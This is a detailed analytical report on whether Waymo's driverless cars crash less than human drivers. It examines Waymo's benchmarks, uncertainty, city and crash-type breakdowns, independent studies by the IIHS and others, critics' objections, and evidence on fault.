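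Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so a fleet with the same underlying risk might have had 170 or 195 over the same distance. Waymo expresses this uncertainty with 95 percent confidence intervals. For crash rates, it bases them on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. For 182 crashes, the interval runs from about 157 to 210, or from 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. For the percentage reduction, Waymo pools its crashes with the human ones and calculates the range of true rates that could have produced the observed split between the two.

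Nearly all the statistical uncertainty in the comparison comes from the smaller group, so it matters little that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. Using an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, Waymo reports that once the human benchmark has more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the confidence interval. The larger uncertainty, which the interval does not cover, is whether the benchmark is right.

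Serious crashes are much rarer. A reduction of 94.8 percent, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had three, against about 58 expected. According to the city figures, one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. With so few crashes, the interval for Waymo's count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85 and 99 percent. Waymo's announcement also described the result as "20x fewer" serious crashes, but the same data would fit seven times fewer or ninety times fewer. The evidence that Waymo's serious-crash rate is far below the benchmark is strong, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

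The 95 percent figure also probably reflects less progress than it seems to. Waymo reported 92 percent at 170 million miles and 94 percent at 220 million. If the human rate stayed near its present 0.21 per million miles, three Waymo crashes would produce all of these figures. The improvement would then reflect 100 million more miles without another confirmed serious crash, which is good news but doesn't show that the software got better. The three crashes don't include any for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report. A fourth would lower the figure to 93 percent.

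Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because they are so rare that it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers. It counts fatal crashes in its other categories.

All these totals also combine every driverless mile since 2020, across several generations of hardware and software. Waymo says this is normal practice in safety research because splitting the miles leaves too few crashes to analyse. But a decline in safety would show up slowly in the hub's figures. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the cumulative rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.80, and the headline reduction would have fallen from 82 percent to 79.

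### Results by city

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does. The crash counts here are each city's rates multiplied by its mileage.

| Area | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 52 | 180 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 55 | 553 |
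| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 58 | 167 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 11 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 7 | 56 |

San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would be expected to have. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction would be 73 percent. The overall reduction therefore depends a good deal on where the cars drive, and it will shrink if Waymo grows fastest in places like Los Angeles, even if its cars drive as well as before.

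It is hard to say how much of the gap between San Francisco and Los Angeles is real. San Francisco is denser, and the reweighting gives extra weight to its most dangerous districts. But the benchmark also depends on how often the police in each place record crashes, and the same 32 percent correction applies to both. If officers in Los Angeles record a smaller share of minor injuries, the human rate there is too low and the 65 percent figure understates Waymo's advantage.

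Airbag crashes are a partial check on the injury results, because counting them does not depend on anyone claiming to be hurt. Waymo's rate of these crashes is 77 percent lower than that of human drivers in both Phoenix and Los Angeles and 84 percent lower in San Francisco. The reductions vary much less between cities than those for injuries, so some of the variation in the injury results may come from how people and police report injuries.

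### Results by type of crash

Waymo's advantage is greatest in the kinds of crash that usually begin with somebody's mistake at a junction or loss of control. These are the injury crashes through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected for humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
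| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideswipe and other lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash (a later impact in a chain) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

The rows add up to 167 Waymo crashes, about 15 short of the total. The injury chart has no row for head-on collisions, which may account for the difference.

Intersections contribute most to Waymo's lower injury crash rate, since they produce about 40 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and Waymo has avoided nearly all of them. This fits the company's simulations of Chandler's fatal crashes. The single-vehicle result is also unsurprising, since a car that does not speed and has no drunk or sleeping driver rarely leaves the road by itself.

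Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and are the type where it improves least on human drivers, with a reduction of 48 percent, compared with about 89 percent for all other types together. The 48 percent is better than it looks, because the benchmark counts both vehicles when one human driver runs into the back of another. In about half of the 169 expected rear-end crashes, the counted vehicle should therefore be the one that was hit. If Waymo's cars never ran into anyone but were hit from behind as often as human drivers, the reduction would be about 50 percent.

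This is an inference, because the hub does not separate the two roles, but it fits the numbers closely. If it is right, Waymo has almost eliminated crashes in which its car hits the one in front but has made little difference to those in which someone hits the Waymo. Involvement rates cannot show whether a car could prevent more of the second kind by braking earlier and more gently or by not stopping where people don't expect it.

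The pattern is the same for airbag crashes. Waymo had 12 at intersections, where human drivers would be expected to have 241, and 34 rear-end crashes against an expected 57. It also had 9 head-on airbag crashes against an expected 13 and 19 secondary ones against an expected 30, but neither of these last two differences is statistically significant.

### The average driver as the yardstick

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of all passenger-car drivers in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A critic can fairly object that this average is too easy to beat, and that a new technology should be safer than a sober, attentive driver in a recent model.

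Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars affect road safety as it stands, which is how researchers have judged earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It also says that police reports can identify crashes involving drunk drivers, but that calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles drunk people drive, which nobody records. Waymo does use a sober driver with eyes on the road as the reference in its simulated tests, where it can define such a driver in software.

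The better benchmark depends on what a robotaxi ride replaces. If a passenger leaving a bar would otherwise have driven home, a benchmark that includes drunk drivers is appropriate and may even understate her crash risk. If she would have called an Uber, the right comparison is a working driver, who is probably sober. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless pilot miles to the state, too few to conclude much about injuries. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

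Excluding drunk and distracted drivers would lower the human benchmark, possibly by a lot. But to match Waymo's injury-crash rate, a careful human would have to crash 5.6 times less often than the average driver on the same streets, and 2.8 times less often to cut Waymo's advantage to 50 percent. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92 percent lower than that of all drivers and 90 percent lower than that of drivers in newer cars.

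Waymo's comparison also does not account for empty cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while nearly half of Waymo's miles are now driven with nobody aboard. An empty car has fewer potential casualties in any crash, which makes Waymo's injury rate look better. The company answers that injuries to people outside the car count as well, and that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard. The airbag reduction is the same 82 percent, without any correction for underreporting, which makes it perhaps the most trustworthy of the three headline figures. Airbags inside the Waymo deployed 0.05 times per million miles, against 1.06 for human-driven cars, so in most of Waymo's airbag crashes only the other vehicle's airbags deployed.

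### Driving at night

The hub adjusts for where Waymo drives but not for when. The government traffic data are annual averages, so the comparison treats a mile driven at noon the same as one driven at 2 a.m. Waymo's 170-million-mile announcement compared its cars with humans "in the same driving conditions", which overstated how closely the conditions matched.

Leaving time of day out of the human crash rate probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. Chen and colleagues found a 2016 study of San Francisco traffic that broke miles down by time of day. Waymo drove 40.5 percent of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when crash rates are high, compared with 24.1 percent for human drivers. Adjusting for this difference raised the human rate by 5 percent for injury crashes and 16 percent for airbag crashes. The effect on fatal crashes was too uncertain to draw a conclusion.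 The traffic data were old, and Chen and colleagues could not adjust for time and place together.

A newer Waymo study covers 127 million miles and matches human drivers by location, day of the week and hour together. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reprinted the company's summary of it. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people driving at the same hours in the same places, and 189 of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

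That is 2.8 avoided crashes per million miles, a little below the hub's 3.1. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover different periods and a different mix of cities, but it doesn't suggest that ignoring time of day greatly distorted the hub's result. The night figures are also relevant to the argument about drunk drivers, who are most common at those hours. Outside the overnight hours, Waymo still had 170 fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

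### Freeways

Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets. This was appropriate when its driverless cars stayed off freeways, as they did in the data that Chen and colleagues used, but Waymo now drives on freeways too. People have fewer crashes per mile on freeways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians. In Waymo's study of the 50 largest US urban areas, as Awan reprinted it, the human rate of fatal crashes was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Comparing Waymo's freeway miles with a surface-street benchmark would therefore exaggerate its advantage.

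Waymo does not fully explain how it handles freeway driving in this comparison. It describes the comparison as one for surface streets and plans to report freeways separately once it has driven enough miles on them. But it presents the 271.3 million miles as all the miles it has driven without a human driver, and it states elsewhere on the hub that the analysis includes all crashes in rider-only operation. It does not state whether it removed freeway miles from the total or freeway crashes from the count. The data dictionary that Waymo published in September 2025 lists no field for road type. A reader could identify freeway crashes by hand from the location descriptions, but the mileage files give no way to separate freeway miles from the rest.

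The possible error is small if few of the miles were on freeways. If 10 percent of the 271.3 million miles were on freeways, and people had injury crashes there 2.3 times less often, the same ratio as for fatal crashes, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 3.56. Waymo's reduction would then fall from 82 percent to 81. If 30 percent of the miles were on freeways, the reduction would be about 79 percent. The possible error will grow as Waymo sends more of its cars onto freeways, but Waymo could remove it by publishing its miles by road type.

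## What outside researchers found when they checked the crash data

Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark, counted the crashes and supplied the mileage for the company's comparison with human drivers. In April, Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that all ten people who wrote the research behind Waymo's headline claim work for the company. Waymo had already told Gizmodo that its papers were peer-reviewed and that researchers could use the raw data. The files Waymo publishes include its mileage in each small area of a city, so outsiders can rebuild its adjustment for location. But few outsiders had used the files by January 2026, when Timothy Lee, a journalist who regularly checks Waymo's crash reports, said in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that "no one else has picked up the baton." In July the IIHS, the insurers' research body, published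 its own comparison.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS funded the study, which is a preprint submitted to a journal. Waymo accounts for unreported human crashes by raising the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues instead excluded Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

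The researchers started with 1,692 records that companies had filed under the Standing General Order. Many were updates or duplicates, as when Cruise and its owner General Motors both reported the same crash, and 977 distinct incidents remained. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the incident was not really a crash, as when the arm of a parking gate came down on a car. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge. That left 736 crashes with the automation engaged, involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

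For each of the 736 crashes, three researchers asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, they assumed nobody would have called the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and to be cautious they counted both groups, a total of 159, or 22 percent. Waymo had 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

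Waymo's published mileage for the period was 50 million, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The city results vary a good deal:

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
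|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result can be ignored, since one fewer crash would have changed it from 4 percent higher than the human rate to roughly 48 percent lower. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 percent. The human rate there also looks too low. In the San Francisco area, 53 percent of the crashes in police records involved an injury, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles and 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that Bay Area police record relatively few crashes without injuries. On injury crashes alone, San Francisco's result is close to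 those of the other two cities. The human rate in Phoenix may be too high, because Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

The overall result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged that a reasonable person would report. Driverless Waymos had 372 crashes in the sample, and counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But about 203 reportable crashes would be enough to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded roughly 140 of the 308 crashes they rejected for Waymo to do no better than human drivers.

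Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the federal data, which mentioned police in 16 percent of the crashes they had rejected, 42 percent of the possible ones and 68 percent of the reportable ones. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. Their figures don't quite support that. Sixteen percent of the 577 rejected crashes is about 92, and adding the police mentions in the other two groups gives around 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would lower the reduction to about 64 percent. Police can attend a crash without writing a report, so this adjustment may be too large.

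The result does not extend to other companies. About 35 percent of Cruise's crashes passed the test, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's, and Cruise published too little mileage data for the researchers to calculate a rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used mileage data from California's regulators and found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise's was much higher.

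### Two routes to nearly the same figure

Teoh and colleagues found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own 82 percent, although they made different choices at nearly every step.

| | Waymo's data hub | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | Through December 2024 |
| Minor injuries | Counts every alleged injury, and raises the human rate by 47 percent for unreported crashes | Drops Waymo crashes that a person would not report, and leaves the human rate alone |
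| Human drivers | Same counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives | Whole urban area, unweighted |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |

Waymo's figures are about two and a half times higher for both its cars and human drivers, so the ratio between them barely changes. This is good evidence that the 82 percent reduction does not come from the correction for unreported crashes, the most debatable step in Waymo's method. The agreement is less certain than it looks, though, because seven of Waymo's 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity. If all seven belonged in the injury count, the reduction would be about 72 percent.

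The two methods differ most for San Francisco, where Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's corrections for unreported crashes and location account for a factor of about two. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of area, because the IIHS comparison includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove almost entirely in the city. Waymo's choice matches its cars better, but the difference means the IIHS study does not confirm the 90 percent reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco.

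Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by whether the car hit another vehicle or was hit, which Waymo's hub does not do. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference. This supports the inference from Waymo's own totals that its cars rarely hit others from behind but still get hit. Collisions with cyclists were the only type of crash with no sign of improvement. Waymo had three, a rate 19 percent above the human one, but with so few crashes the true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high.

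### How the mix of crashes differs

Because most operators do not publish their mileage, Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (November 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, which can be done without mileage data. The comparison does not show how often automated cars crash, and a larger share of one kind of crash does not mean a larger risk of it. For example, a fleet that halved its rear-end crashes and eliminated every other kind would have only rear-end crashes.

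Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 incidents between 2021 and August 2026. The comparison data for human drivers come from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes in police records, which so far ends in 2024. Only 828 of the automated incidents fall within the years it covers. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each one to a crash type in the federal sample based on the company's narrative.

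To adjust for the difference in reporting, Jang used two cut-offs and accepted a finding only if it held under both. The first was objective and required at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The second was a written version of the reasonable-person test. Under this version, 26.8 percent of the crashes the IIHS had studied qualified, compared with 21.6 percent in the IIHS researchers' count. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, the IIHS's 68 percent figure would fall to about 61 percent.

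Two kinds of crash consistently made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was between 23 and 46 percent of the human share. For crashes involving only one vehicle, it was between 19 and 56 percent. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because the model's errors worked against it, by putting too many crashes into that category. Jang could not directly measure the model's accuracy on turns.

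No type of crash was reliably more common than among human drivers. Reversing crashes at first looked ten times as common and same-direction sideswipes twice as common, but the difference came from how tows were counted. Companies send a tow truck when an automated car cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the severe group, and sideswipes became rarer than among human drivers.

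An older study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), seems to contradict the finding on turns. It matched crashes by their conditions and found automated vehicles less likely to crash than human drivers in most situations, but about twice as likely when turning and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study combined automated driving systems with driver-assistance systems, in which a human does part of the driving, so its data are weak evidence about a driverless Waymo.

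For rear-end crashes, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates risk without mileage. How often a group of cars gets struck from behind depends mostly on how much they drive, so the method uses that count in place of mileage and compares it with how often the same cars strike others. In two-car crashes, human drivers as a whole strike exactly as often as they get struck, a ratio of 1. The ratio for the driverless cars was 0.12, or about 12 crashes in which they struck another car for every 100 in which they were struck. The IIHS counts for Waymo, 2 striking and 13 struck, give a similar ratio of 0.15, though both calculations use the same federal reports.

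The method fails if automated cars invite rear-end crashes, for instance by braking abruptly, because they would be struck more often than their mileage warrants and the ratio would make them look safer than they are. Jang looked for this and found that the automated cars were stationary at impact in 52 percent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. That does not rule out hard braking, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when it is hit. The IIHS rate per mile is better evidence that Waymos do not provoke many of these crashes. If they did, other drivers would hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars, but IIHS estimated that this happened 40 percent less often.

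Jang also found a problem with the crash narratives, which the companies write. In 26 crashes the coded contact data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model identified it as such from the narratives in only 7. The model tended to follow the companies' framing even when instructed to consider only the geometry of the contact, so Jang used the coded data for the rear-end ratio. Teoh and colleagues took the striking role from the narratives, so they may have missed some crashes in which a Waymo was the striking vehicle, although human readers might be harder to mislead.

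### The critics and the answers to them

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the main academic objections for Bloomberg in January, before either outside study appeared. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of robotaxi safety and that outsiders lacked the raw data. A reply in The Argument said that anyone can download the crash reports and that Lee could think of nothing obvious missing from Waymo's crash statistics. The IIHS study has since answered part of Liu's objection by using human crash rates that Waymo did not choose.

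Waymo still controls what the reports contain. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely. Only two of 738 were unusable, so the redactions had little effect on the overall rate, but they make it harder to judge what a car did wrong in any one crash.

Liu also thought the comparison unfair because Waymo then drove mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while human drivers also used faster roads. The IIHS left out freeways but not fast arterial roads. About a fifth of the human crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Nobody can adjust for this without mileage by speed limit, and it is unclear which way it biases the comparison because slow city streets have more junctions and pedestrians.

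Liu also worried that robotaxi passengers would not wear seat belts. In the IIHS data, 5 of the 33 Waymos with people aboard in the reportable crashes had at least one person unbelted.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long written about automated-vehicle safety, reasoned that robotaxis would injure fewer occupants partly because they carry fewer people. A taxi usually carries a driver alone or a driver and a passenger, an average of 1.5 people, while a robotaxi carries nobody or one person, an average of 0.5, so he would expect a third as much harm to occupants even if the cars drove equally well. Jang measured part of this effect. Among the more serious crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones involved an injury, against 66 percent of the human ones. For driverless cars with somebody aboard, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explained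 about 42 percent of the gap. That gap is only in how often a crash hurts someone, and Waymo also has fewer crashes.

Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. Waymo updates its cars frequently, and he argued that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because miles driven on the old version are weak evidence of how safe the new one is. Resetting used to be impractical because too few miles would remain, but Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, as many as in the entire IIHS study. One quarter's miles would be enough to detect a large change in ordinary crashes if Waymo published its mileage by software version.

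Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argued that a safety claim is incomplete without information on "the nature of human babysitting", meaning remote assistance. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, too few to watch each car continuously. But Waymo has not published how often remote staff's advice prevents a crash, and the federal form does not distinguish advice from remote driving. The crash rate is still a fair measure of the whole service, including its remote staff, but it would be a poorer guide to the safety of a larger fleet with fewer staff per car.

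The most damaging claim concerned deaths and came from Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. The Argument pointed out that the Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes, while the human figure counts deaths. Counted the same way as Waymo's, human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo slightly better. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's two crashes involved three and seven vehicles, so its share is 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

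Neither correction shows that Waymos kill fewer people, because one more crash could reverse the result. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths would take around 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about 2035 at its current pace and sooner if the fleet grows as planned.

More fundamentally, Koopman objects to using averages at all. "The comparison to humans is valid, but the net statistical approach is not," he wrote, predicting that the public will judge robotaxis one incident at a time. The standard he has in mind, as described in Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, is a careful driver who slows down outside a busy school before any child runs into the road. An average crash rate cannot show whether Waymo meets that standard, and it does not count a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a rate below the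 human one does not make a service "safe". Still, an average is the right evidence for deciding whether the cars make the roads safer overall, even though it is poor at finding defects.

### The New York comparison and its retraction

In July 2026 a group at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy organisation Open Plans compared Waymo with a stricter benchmark, the city's professional drivers. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes with a death or serious injury.

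That second figure was based on three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes in New York's for-hire fleet. With only three Waymo crashes, the data are consistent with a Waymo rate anywhere from about a third of the professional drivers' rate to more than four times that rate. Miller (2026) added in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of the three crashes, the Waymo was empty and waiting at a red light.

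By 7 August the researchers had retracted the safety analysis in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* They cited discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes and in its definitions, according to the editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The report's current page calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" but too short for definitive conclusions. The retraction leaves open whether Waymo is safer than professional drivers, and a sound comparison would need the same definition of a serious crash for both.

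### What nobody outside Waymo has checked

About 221 million of Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles came after the IIHS study period ended, including all the driving in Atlanta and on freeways. Nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced the reductions Waymo reports, 95 percent for serious injuries and 82 percent for airbag crashes, or its adjustment for location. Waymo's study with Swiss Re uses insurance claims, a separate source of crash data, but is not independent of the company.

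The IIHS study is also less independent of Waymo than its authorship suggests. It uses Waymo's crash reports and mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such comparisons. Such collaboration is normal in a small field and does not make the result suspect, but any error in Waymo's mileage would carry over into the IIHS's rates. California's regulators collect mileage reports that could be used to check a little over half of the total, but the only figure for Phoenix is Waymo's.

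Researchers without Waymo's exact mileage have to estimate it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, estimated Waymo's miles in four cities from the company's public announcements. Its plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles gives a rate of 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles.

Teoh and colleagues asked for a national requirement to report mileage by month and location, one clearly marked record per crash, and a ban on fully redacted narratives. Two months earlier, NHTSA had declined to add mileage to its order. The researchers acknowledged that reading every narrative by hand will not work for much longer. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous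 monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

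## Who was at fault in the serious and fatal crashes

Waymo and the IIHS both count every crash that involves a Waymo, so a robotaxi hit by a speeding driver at a red light counts the same as one that runs the light. NHTSA's crash report form covers what each vehicle was doing, the damage and the injuries, but it has no entry for fault. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), an entry in a third-party tracker of robotaxis, describes a collision between an SUV and a stopped Waymo. The SUV's driver was probably at fault, but the tracker includes a warning that involvement "does not establish responsibility, fault, or an NHTSA safety finding."

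Researchers count every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault, because nobody can reliably assign blame in millions of human crashes. Brad Templeton, a Forbes columnist who once advised Waymo, argues that robotaxi crashes should also be examined for fault (Templeton, 2026, *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*). This is useful in practice because a flaw in the Waymo Driver is present in every car that runs it, while a crash caused by someone else's phone use gives Waymo's engineers much less to fix.

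### Police findings and probable cause

Police usually judge fault by traffic law. On 27 August 2026 in Denver, a driver ran into the car ahead and pushed it into the back of an empty Waymo that had stopped at an intersection. Police cited him for following too closely and said there was no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Both human drivers blamed the Waymo, saying it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who then crossed. One of the drivers had not seen anybody crossing.

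Colorado drivers must yield to pedestrians at the intersection even though it has no painted crosswalk. If the pedestrian was there, the Waymo did what the law required. If no pedestrian was there, the driver behind would probably still have received the citation, because he had to leave enough room to stop. The police finding therefore shows who broke the law, but it is weak evidence on whether the Waymo braked without reason.

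The NTSB looks for a crash's probable cause, which is broader than legal fault and can include factors for which nobody would be ticketed. It has not yet determined the cause of the January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a Santa Monica school. Waymo and the local police are both parties to that investigation. The board investigates too few road crashes, and takes too long on each, to help much in assessing Waymo's overall record.

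### Insurance claims

When a driver causes a crash, the other party can claim against that driver's liability insurance, so liability claims per mile come closer to measuring fault than crashes per mile do. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found substantially fewer claims for both property damage and bodily injury than for human drivers matched to Waymo's service areas by zip code.

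The second study, published in 2024, covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. These were 88 and 92 percent fewer, respectively, than human drivers in the same areas would have had, which implies about 75 property-damage and 25 bodily-injury claims for human drivers.

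Swiss Re also compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, which have driver-assistance features that can prevent some crashes. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars would have had over the same distance. Their drivers would have had about 20 injury claims.

Both differences were statistically significant, but two injury claims is a small number. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which would put the true reduction compared with all drivers between about 71 and 99 percent.

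The 92 percent is larger than the 82 percent reduction that Waymo reports for all injury crashes. One would expect this if other people cause most of the crashes that Waymos still have, though the two figures also cover different periods and use different data on human drivers.

Claims can overstate or understate a company's fault. People may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against another motorist, and the company may settle a weak claim to avoid publicity. But footage from the car's cameras can defeat a false claim, and the cameras probably discourage some. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash, so the last months of a study may look better than they were. Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles is only about one for every dozen crashes in Waymo's federal reports, so claims are little help in judging minor collisions.

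Swiss Re has some reason to get the numbers right, since an insurer that underestimates crashes loses money. But it did the studies with Waymo, and outsiders cannot read the claim files, unlike federal crash reports. The second study is also getting old and covers less than a tenth of Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo still described the work as in peer review in late 2026.

### Reading the reports one by one

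Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, has published three reviews of who was at fault in Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, based on Waymo's federal reports. Ars Technica has also run this work. Boing Boing's *Waymo robotaxis drive better than humans* (2025) summarised the first review. The second was *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, and the latest is *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

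| Period | Crashes | Who seemed to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to February 2025 | 38 | Waymo clearly in 1; uncertain in 3 |
| Mid-February to mid-August 2025 | 45 | Others mostly or wholly in 37; arguable in 4; no driving error in 4 |
| Mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | 78 | Mixed or unclear in 4; nearly all the rest down to others |

In the latest review, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 crashes. Half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. In one of these, an SUV driver cut off a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose. Another 12 involved someone running into a moving Waymo, for example by crossing into its lane. In two crashes, nobody hit the Waymo.

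Sorting crashes by who struck whom is quick and fairly objective, but it can miss bad driving by the car that was hit. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and a car hit it from behind. Another began to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights before the car behind hit it, and Waymo gave no explanation. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle rear-ended it. In an earlier Phoenix crash, a Waymo braked for a cat but hit it anyway, and several cars behind then ran into the Waymo and each other.

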